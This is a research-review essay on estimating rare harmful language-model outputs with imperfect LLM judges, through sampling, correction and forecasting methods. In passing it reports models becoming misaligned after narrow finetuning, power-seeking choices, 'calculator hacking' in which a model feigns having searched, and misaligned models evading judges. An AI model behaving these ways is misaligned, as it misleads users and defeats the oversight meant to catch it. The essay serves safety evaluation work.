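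In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) used the median of five judges' scores to assess 2,849 answers to medical questions. The judges scored seven kinds of harm from 0 to 1, and an answer counted as critical if its median score for any kind was at least 0.4. Three of the judges each gave the score farthest from the median in 12% to 14% of cases. One of these, Nemotron-30B, scored privacy harm at more than twice the jury's average, though all the judges' privacy scores were close to zero. Privacy contributed to only one of the 235 critical verdicts.

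Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa consider it a strength that the median discards lone high scores, because this suppresses the biases of individual judges. They may be right, but no physician labeled the answers, so the study cannot show how many of those scores were valid warnings rather than mistakes.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on students' faulty programs and compared the judgments with human labels. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, and a majority vote of the models caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Most individual models did little better, but their overall accuracy looked high because most of the feedback was valid.

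When Jain and colleagues let any four judges reject an item, the share of invalid feedback caught rose to 30.9%, but the rule also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. In a million outputs, ten of them dangerous, that false-alarm rate would produce about 45,000 false alarms. Letting a minority of judges veto an output is therefore practical only if false alarms are rare or take little effort to check.

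### Dropping outputs on which graders disagree

An evaluator might treat disagreement between graders as a sign of an unreliable score and drop the output. Suppose the example also has a second grader, which has the same rate of false alarms but gives the top score to only half of the dangerous outputs. If the two graders err independently, they disagree on 0.2% of the harmless outputs and 50% of the dangerous ones. Dropping every output they disagree on would remove five of the ten dangerous outputs but shrink the data set by only about 0.2%.

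With real judges, such a rule could remove far more. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), all three judges agreed on only about 22% of some 280,000 answers. The study used the majority verdict, but keeping only the unanimous cases would have discarded more than 200,000 answers. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) ran one judge with three different prompts on about 2.46 million outputs and sent the 611,710 unresolved cases (24.9%) to a further panel.

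The losses would also be greater for some kinds of harm than for others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave similar verdicts on answers about violence. But in a category that included advice on regulated subjects, one judge, Haiku, called most answers unsafe while the others did not. Dropping disagreements would leave fewer cases in that category, where the judges most need checking.

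A third label avoids this problem. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) labeled 37,660 answers to risky Chinese-language queries as safe, unsafe or disputed, and three experts audited samples. Users of the data can count the disputed answers as safe, as unsafe or separately, and see how much the choice changes the results.

### Published exclusion rules

Research on emergent misalignment includes several clearly stated rules for excluding answers. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. In a common procedure, a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Researchers discard answers with a coherence score below about 50, then count a remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. The coherence rule is meant to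 exclude gibberish, which may get a low alignment score without revealing anything about how the model would behave. This is sensible, but the rule can also remove harmful answers.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists all its filters in order. In some experiments it first removes answers that are mostly Python code. It then removes answers with a coherence score of 50 or less, and finally those without a numerical alignment score. Some of the models were trained on insecure code, and if they wrote it in an ordinary conversation, those answers would not count as misaligned. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a similar rule and also leaves out refusals.

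Excluded answers can far outnumber those found to be misaligned. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) collected 1,200 answers from a model trained on aesthetic preferences. The coherence rule removed 282 of them, and 54 of the remaining 918, or 5.9%, were misaligned. Over all 1,200 answers, the rate would be 4.5% if none of the excluded answers were misaligned and 28% if all of them were. An automated judge made these decisions, and the description of the procedure doesn't mention that any person read the excluded answers.

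Harmful training can itself make answers incoherent, and the rule then removes more answers from the models that training changed most. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models before and after such training. For one of them, Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The study warns that the remaining answers may be unrepresentative and separately reports the answers that its judges could not score.

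An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows how misleading the resulting rate can be. The researchers made increasingly strong changes to a model's internal activity to make it misaligned. At a strength of 0.3, 45.4% of the answers were misaligned and 98.1% were coherent. At 0.5, the misalignment rate fell to 5.4%, but only 4.7% of the answers were still coherent, and 87.4% of those were misaligned. The paper explains that the model had not recovered. The researchers had decided in advance to leave the stronger settings out of their main analysis.

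Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa likewise report that excluding 151 empty answers may have biased their results. Of these, 98 were answers to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The jury found 121 critical answers among the other 902 MedQA answers, or 13.4%. If the model had answered all 1,000 questions, the rate could have been from 12.1% to 21.9%.

### When the extreme scores are wrong

There is a strong case for discarding extreme scores when most of them are mistakes. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that LLM judges overrate the harm of replies such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with nothing after them. These replies help nobody, but they could fill the top of a harm scale. In the million-output example, an evaluator who reported every top score as a dangerous output would overstate the number of dangerous outputs a hundredfold.

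This problem grows when an evaluation looks for the worst of many outputs. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, one mistaken verdict among 10,000 answers was enough to count a request as having produced a harmful answer. If their judge had wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would have flagged at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if every answer was safe. The judge cannot have been that unreliable for every model, since it flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, but its errors may account for part of the rise for other models.

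How often an automated judge's harmful verdicts are right depends on how common harmful outputs are. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a person checked 80 outputs, confirmed all 14 that the judge had flagged as misaligned and found 20 more that it had missed. On a separate sample of 320, the judge caught 85.1% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. Misaligned answers were common in these experiments. If only 10 outputs in a million were dangerous, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 11,000 harmless outputs and eight or nine dangerous ones, so nearly all of its flags would be wrong.

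Reviewers' time is also limited. At two minutes each, reading the 1,010 top-scored outputs takes one person about 34 hours. If the grader gave the top score to 1% of harmless outputs instead of 0.1%, reading the roughly 10,000 top-scored outputs would take more than eight working weeks. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real case may start to dismiss top-scored outputs too quickly.

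These are good reasons to leave unverified extreme scores out of an average and not to report them as confirmed dangers, but they don't justify deleting the outputs without reading them. The table compares the options for the million-output example.

| Treatment of the top-scored outputs | Average score | Dangerous outputs still on record | Outputs to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the average without review | 20.08 | 10 | 0 |
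| Leave them out of the average but keep and review them | 20.00 | 10 | about 1,010 |
| Delete them without review | 20.00 | 0.5 on average | 0 |

An evaluator can leave outputs with extreme scores out of the average but still review them. This gives the same average as deleting them and keeps every dangerous output on record. The evaluator should publish the exclusion rule, how many outputs it removed and how many of those someone read. Readers then know that a result exists even if its value is uncertain, as with a censored score.

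When there are too many outputs to read, reviewers can use a second grader's scores to choose which to read first. Suppose the second grader gives high scores to 95% of the dangerous outputs in the flagged group and 1% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first grader's. Reviewers would then find about nine dangerous outputs among the first 19 they read. Shared errors would make the ordering less useful, so the evaluator should keep the remaining outputs and report how many are unread. Reviewers can also group near-identical outputs, such as the empty "Sure" replies, and read only a few from each group. If they still cannot read everything, statistical methods for rare events can help them estimate the number of dangerous outputs.

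### Low ozone readings over Antarctica

NASA scientists who worked on the data dispute a famous story about discarded outliers. According to the story, NASA's satellite recorded the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but its software threw out the very low readings as errors, and NASA found them only after British scientists published their own measurements in May 1985.

The software relied on standard ozone profiles for totals between 200 and 650 Dobson units, a measure of the ozone above a point. It flagged readings below 180 units as suspect because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018), the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984 and soon noticed the problem. After ruling out a satellite fault, they compared the readings with data from a ground station at the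 South Pole.

The station had reported about 300 units, a normal value, which cast doubt on the satellite readings. But its staff had used the wrong wavelengths, so its figures were wrong. The station's measurements from October 1984 confirmed the satellite readings, and the NASA team submitted a summary of the low values to a conference in December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared.

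In a letter that Pukelsheim (1990) printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, McPeters explains that the popular story that NASA's software discarded the ozone data came from a television interview. In it, a colleague who had not been directly involved in processing the data gave a wrong answer about why NASA had not reported the hole first. McPeters explains that the software flagged questionable data but never simply threw them out.

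The popular version is partly right, because the software did leave the flagged readings out of its normal results. The NASA team had to extend the standard profiles to lower values before it could map the ozone hole. Joseph Farman, who led the British study, was more critical of NASA. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he says the software flagged about 70% of the October data while nobody was looking. The December 1984 submission shows that the NASA team had noticed the low values by then, but not how quickly it noticed them.

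Schmidt, a climate scientist, attributes the delay mainly to poor communication. In October 1983, Farman's colleague Jonathan Shanklin had written to another NASA center to ask whether satellite data could confirm the low readings, but there is no record that the question reached the satellite team.

Farman and the NASA scientists agree that NASA kept the flagged readings, which allowed the team to reprocess them. The flagged readings were right and the trusted South Pole figures were mistaken, which also shows the danger of deleting an extreme score because a second source gives a normal one.

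## How can rare dangerous outputs be counted with an imperfect grader?

In the earlier example of a million outputs, about 1,010 get the top score but only ten are dangerous, so counting every top-scored output would greatly overstate the number of dangerous ones. Counting only the top-scored outputs that a reviewer confirms removes the false alarms but misses any dangerous output with a lower score. A sound count therefore also requires reviewing some of the outputs that the grader didn't flag.

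### Weighted review of a sample

The evaluator first decides how likely each output is to be reviewed, usually giving high-scored outputs a better chance. People then judge the selected outputs, and each dangerous one counts as one divided by its chance of review:

estimated number of dangerous outputs = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ.

Summing yᵢ/πᵢ over the reviewed outputs gives an estimate of the number of dangerous outputs. Here πᵢ is the chance that output i is reviewed, and yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer finds it dangerous and 0 if not. A dangerous output with a 1 in 500 chance of review adds 500 to the total if it is reviewed and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds exactly 1. This is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) explains that it is unbiased for any sampling design in which every item has some chance of selection.

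Suppose reviewers read all 1,010 top-scored outputs and a random 2,000 of the other 998,990. They would confirm nine or ten dangerous outputs in the top-scored group and almost certainly find none in the random sample. Their estimate of nine or ten would be close to the truth, but the sample would be too small to confirm it. If 0.15% of the lower-scored outputs were dangerous, the chance of finding none in 2,000 would still be 0.9985^2000, or about 5%. Their result is therefore compatible with as many as 1,500 missed dangerous outputs per million. If they read only the top-scored outputs, they could not put any upper limit on the number the grader missed.

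To bring the limit down to ten per million, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 lower-scored outputs without finding a dangerous one. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours. If they found one dangerous output among the 2,000, the estimate would rise by 500 per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 2,800.

Shifting reviews towards suspicious outputs finds more of the missed cases but raises the upper limit on how many dangerous outputs the rest could contain. Suppose 9,000 of the lower-scored outputs have the second-highest score. If reviewers read 1,000 of these and only 1,000 of the remaining 989,990, and find nothing dangerous, the upper limit is about 27 dangerous outputs for the suspicious group and almost 3,000 for the remainder.

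The grader's false positives don't bias this method, since the grader only influences which outputs people read. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this argument for sampling comments by a classifier's score, where a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but a person still makes the final decision. Disagreement between graders can also guide which outputs people read. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), a study of administrative texts, sorted them into six groups by the votes of three language models and had people label a sample from every group, so it didn't have to drop the disputed texts.

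### When a language model does the reviewing

Human review is expensive, so some organizations use a language model to label the sample as well. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content violating a policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

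views × (risk score + ε),

where the risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models and ε is a small constant that gives even the safest-looking item some chance. A language model labels the selected items, and the estimate divides each item's views by its chance of selection. The risk score therefore affects precision but not the average result.

Uneven sampling requires uneven weights, which make the estimate less precise. Dobi and colleagues monitor this with the effective sample size, (Σaᵢ)²/Σaᵢ², where aᵢ is the weight of item i. If 990 items have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100, the 1,000 items give about as much precision as 39 equally weighted ones. A single violation among the ten heavy items can then determine the estimate. Meta also samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and warns that very rare violations still require a very large sample.

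Labeling by a language model cut Pinterest's costs by more than a factor of ten, but the labels now bring in the false positives that human review had kept out. If the labeler catches a share r of the violations and wrongly flags a share f of the other items, the measured prevalence is

measured = r × true + f × (1 − true).

When violations are rare, f matters far more than r. Dobi and colleagues consider a case where the true prevalence and f are both 0.1%. About half of the measured violations are then false, so the measured prevalence is nearly twice the true one. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the measured prevalence by only a tenth of the true value. They therefore tune their instructions to the labeler to keep false positives low, and they treat any sudden rise as suspect until experts have examined the items that influenced it most. Experts usually find that the false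 positives are borderline rather than harmless. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close f is to the true prevalence in practice.

Tests on balanced data can hide the problem. In *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of hidden intentions in model outputs, GPT-4.1's flags were usually right when half of the test cases were positive, but not when only 5% were. The prevalence in the million-output example is 5,000 times lower than that 5%.

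### Subtracting the expected false positives

If r and f are known, one can solve the equation for the true prevalence:

true = (measured − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Dobi and colleagues apply it when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence and otherwise report the uncorrected figure.

In the million-output example, r is 95%, f is 0.1%, and the measured prevalence is about 1,009.5 per million. With the exact values, the correction gives the right answer, ten per million. But an evaluator who believes f is 0.09% gets 115 per million, and one who believes it is 0.11% gets −95. Estimating f to within 10% takes nearly 400,000 harmless outputs with trusted labels.

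Even if f were known exactly, a million outputs would be too few, because the number of false positives varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 32, more than three times the number of dangerous outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate a judge reports. Here, a limit of ten failures per million becomes a limit of 1,009.5 flags per million, while a perfectly safe model would average 1,000. Telling these rates apart with 80% reliability takes around 70 million graded outputs.

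The share of failures the judge catches, r, is also hard to estimate. *Noisy but Valid* calculates it from the failures in a small set with trusted labels, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a few expert labels with many judge labels. When one output in 100,000 is dangerous, a random set of 2,000 will almost never contain a failure to calculate r from. Evaluators can add dangerous outputs from elsewhere, but the judge may catch a larger or smaller share of those.

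The correction works much better after a first step has raised the prevalence. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for documented harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police crash reports, applies the correction only to reports that an initial search selected, 78% of which are true cases. In the million-output example, the second grader that helped reviewers choose what to read first would flag about nine dangerous and ten harmless outputs among the 1,010 top-scored ones. The number of harmless outputs flagged varies by only about three, so subtracting ten leaves a usable estimate. The estimate covers only the top-scored outputs, so it leaves out any dangerous ones the first grader missed.

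### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

A model in public use may answer a million times as many queries as its developer tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly from Anthropic, proposes a way to estimate the risk at that scale from a small test.

They start from a query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a model's answer to that query shows the behavior in question. Two queries may both produce a harmless answer when tested once, though p is one in a thousand for one of them and one in a billion for the other. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

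1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

For 100,000 queries that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is 63%, even though no single query is especially risky.

In practice a few queries carry most of the risk, so the forecast depends on how quickly the largest values of p grow as the number of queries rises. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the share S of queries scoring above ψ falls exponentially:

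log S(ψ) ≈ b − aψ.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives (b + log n)/a as the score to expect from the riskiest of n queries, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% of probabilities starts at 10⁻¹² and the top 0.1% at 10⁻⁹. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 6.75 at 10,000 queries and about 5.06 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about nine in a million.

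Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of up to 500,000, which they built by drawing some queries repeatedly. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the probabilities instead of a line to the largest ten. The study measured average errors on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts them into the factor by which a typical forecast was off.

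| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten largest | Log-normal fit to all |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |

Many of the probabilities were so small that an error of a factor of 50 had no practical effect. For the riskiest query, the forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The direction of the errors also matters for safety. The line underestimated that query's risk in 34% of cases, while the log-normal fit underestimated it in 72%.

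Other tests used less extreme probabilities. Jones and colleagues gave a model different instructions about its role, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. The forecast of the model's highest probability of choosing that option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

The method does not work on a data set from which the extreme scores have been removed. In a test of 1,000 queries, trimming the top 1% removes the ten highest scores. If an evaluator in the example above did this and then fitted the line to the next ten, treating the remaining 990 queries as the whole test, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from about nine in a million to less than one in ten billion. The log-normal fit gives poor results for a related reason, since the many ordinary queries determine the shape of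 its tail.

Relying on ten values also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test. Jones and colleagues assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, an assumption that may fail if users adapt to the model. They also don't give an uncertainty range for each forecast.

Grader errors could do more damage. Most of the experiments avoided them by computing the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, directly from the model. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled answers and counted those containing a keyword. The typical error for the riskiest query was only a factor of 1.5, but a keyword can also appear in a harmless answer.

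If a grader with a false positive rate of 0.1% judged the samples, queries with true probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million would both appear to have a probability of about 0.1%. The ten highest values would belong to the queries with the most false positives, so the extrapolation would be based on noise. The main experiments don't test this because they don't use a grader.

### Sampling where harm is more common

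These forecasts lack a practical estimate of the probability that a judge considers an answer harmful, which Angell and colleagues' study supplies. If one in 10,000 answers to a query is harmful, 500 ordinary samples have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. An estimate from those samples would usually be zero, and otherwise at least 20 times too high.

Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling. They draw answers from a modified version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then reweight them to recover the original model's rate:

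estimate = (1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ).

Here k is the number of sampled answers, p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and modified models give answer xᵢ, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge labels xᵢ harmful and 0 if not. If the modified model is 5,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/5,000.

In an ideal case, the modified model makes every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely, so half of its answers are harmful. About 250 of 500 samples are then harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate.

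Real weights vary, and a few large ones can dominate the sum. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) therefore looks for a modified model that raises the probability of every harmful answer by a similar factor. If the modified model makes one kind of harm common but leaves another as rare as before, the samples will probably miss the rare kind, and the estimate will not show that it was missed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure in methods that search over inputs. For the rarest targets, these methods often find no input that triggers the behavior and estimate its probability as zero.

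Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples per query. Importance sampling usually matched these results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The comparison can't check estimates much below one in 10,000, because at that rate 10,000 samples contain only one harmful answer on average. It also left out queries for which the 10,000 samples produced no harmful answer. Some of the study's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, far too low to check this way.

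When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning, the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from about one in eight million to 28%. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the risk from another user's wording. But estimates for many wordings can be combined to predict the risk across new queries. If 0.1% of queries have a risk above some level, 1,000 new queries have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of including at least one such query. Using 30% of the reworded queries, Angell and colleagues predicted the highest risks among the other 70% fairly accurately.

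Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would label the original model's answers harmful, which can differ from how often they are harmful. With a true rate of 0.01% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the estimate approaches 0.11% as the number of samples grows, which is 11 times the true rate.

Estimates from small samples are less reliable. In the ideal case above, half of the modified model's answers are harmless, compared with nearly all of the original's, so a typical harmless answer gets a weight of about 2. One false positive among 500 samples adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true rate. It counts as much as 10,000 harmful answers. About 78% of runs would have no false positives and give nearly the right estimate, while the rest would give estimates that are far too high. The effect would be smaller if the judge mostly misjudged borderline answers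 that the modified model also gives more often than the original does.

Angell and colleagues name the judge as a possible source of error and say a capable misaligned model might produce harm the judge can't detect. But they used the same judge for the importance sampling and for the 10,000 ordinary samples, so the close agreement between the two doesn't test the judge's accuracy.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) did check that judge. Two people reviewed 400 answers that it had rated harmful. They agreed with 59% of its verdicts on single answers, and with 54% where it had flagged only one of many answers to a query. That study counted scores of 0.5 or more as harmful, while Angell and colleagues required 0.75, so the verdicts Angell and colleagues relied on may be more accurate. But harmful answers were fairly common in many of the 2025 study's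 tests, and the share of correct flags falls as harm becomes rarer.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty of finding a good modified model by sampling only from the original one. The method repeatedly shifts sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to become harmful. A person or an automated grader still has to decide which finished answers are harmful.

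### Raising the threshold in steps

Importance sampling in this form requires access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. RARETRAP needs only the model's responses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, introduced it in September 2026. It breaks one small probability into a chain of larger ones:

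P(severe) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(severe given the last level).

The method starts with 1,000 prompts from an artificial distribution and measures how severe each response is. The most severe tenth sets the threshold for level 1. The method then makes small random changes to those 100 prompts to generate 900 more, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold. The most severe tenth of the new set determines level 2, and the process repeats until enough responses reach the target.

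One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would produce at least 20,000 tokens. The thresholds rose from 878 to 1,719 to 8,118 tokens, and in the last set 33.5% of responses reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The test took 3,700 responses, and the same number of independent prompts would have produced only one or two that long, too few for a precise estimate.

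Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling in four settings, running it five times in each. In every setting, the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They claim accuracy only over the range of probabilities covered by these comparisons, and the smallest estimate they report for a commercial model is about one in 4,300. Adding levels lets the method estimate smaller probabilities, but nobody has checked its accuracy there.

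The estimates also can't predict how many failures users will see, because the prompts are artificial. Eshra and colleagues used a small language model to define the distribution of prompts, and replacing it with another changed some results greatly. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated chance of an extremely repetitive response was 5.0% with one distribution and 0.09% with the other. The estimates are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts.

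RARETRAP's experiments measured severity by counting tokens or repeated phrases, which a program can do without error. They therefore don't show what would happen if an imperfect grader scored harm. At every level, the method keeps the highest-scored responses, as best-of-N selection does, so it would collect the grader's false positives along with the dangerous outputs. It could correctly estimate that 0.1% of responses receive the top harm score even if 99% of those responses were harmless.

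A harm grader with few levels would also produce many ties in the severity measure, which Eshra and colleagues note can bias the estimate. If a judge gives most responses a 0, there is no distinct top tenth to start from, and a judge that only answers yes or no provides no intermediate levels.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation instead draws its prompts from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes de-identified conversations with an existing model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next response. An automated grader labels the responses, and the share it flags is the forecast for the new model. OpenAI has begun to use the method in its safety reviews before release.

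The study forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior. It also looked back at earlier releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in total. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in seven. Forecasts of the rates were mostly within a factor of two to five.

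Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. Many rates had hardly changed, which made that assumption hard to beat. The simulation did better on the categories that had changed most.

The forecast was worst for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Differences between the simulated and real environments explain most of the largest errors. When Williams and colleagues removed the effect of these differences from the comparison, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

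Deployment simulation uses plain random sampling, so it is less reliable for rare behaviors. Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for them to count on finding it. They assumed that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 responses. A kind with a true rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times on average and have about a 99.5% chance of reaching ten, but rarer kinds might not reach it. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as in weighted review.

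The study can't detect the grader's false positives, because the same grader labeled the simulated and the real responses. Suppose some misbehavior never happens, but the grader wrongly flags five in every 100,000 responses. The forecast and the measured rate would both be five per 100,000, so the forecast would look perfect. Several of the study's rates are low enough for this to matter. In the real conversations, the grader flagged self-harm content in 3.7 responses per 100,000, which false positives alone could produce if the grader wrongly flagged only 0.004% of responses. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. A constant false positive rate affects predictions of direction less, since it raises the old and new rates equally, but it makes proportional changes look smaller than they are.

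### Adding human review to the estimates

These methods would be more informative if people reviewed some of the outputs that the grader flagged and some that it didn't. The true rate has two parts:

true rate = P(flagged) × (share of flagged outputs that are dangerous) + P(not flagged) × (share of unflagged outputs that are dangerous).

Importance sampling or a stepwise method can estimate P(flagged) when it is too small for ordinary sampling, and reviewers can estimate the share of flagged outputs that are dangerous. Multiplying the two gives the rate of outputs that are both flagged and dangerous. In the million-output example, P(flagged) is 0.101%. If reviewers read 300 flagged outputs and find three dangerous ones, this rate is about ten per million, with a 95% interval of two to 29. False positives no longer inflate the estimate, but they still make it less precise.

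With importance sampling, reviewers should select flagged outputs with probability proportional to their weights. A uniform random sample could easily miss the one false positive that accounts for nearly the whole estimate. Pinterest's practice of sending the most influential items to experts serves the same purpose.

The unflagged part is harder to estimate, because even if reviewers read 2,000 outputs and find them all harmless, there could still be as many as 1,500 dangerous outputs per million. Reviewers could lower that limit by reading unflagged outputs from a model modified to give harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results. If the modified model produced the missed kinds of harm 100 times as often, 2,000 reviews could be about as informative as 200,000 ordinary ones. But this would work only for kinds of harm that the modification makes more common, and the people modifying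 the model may overlook the same kinds that the grader misses.
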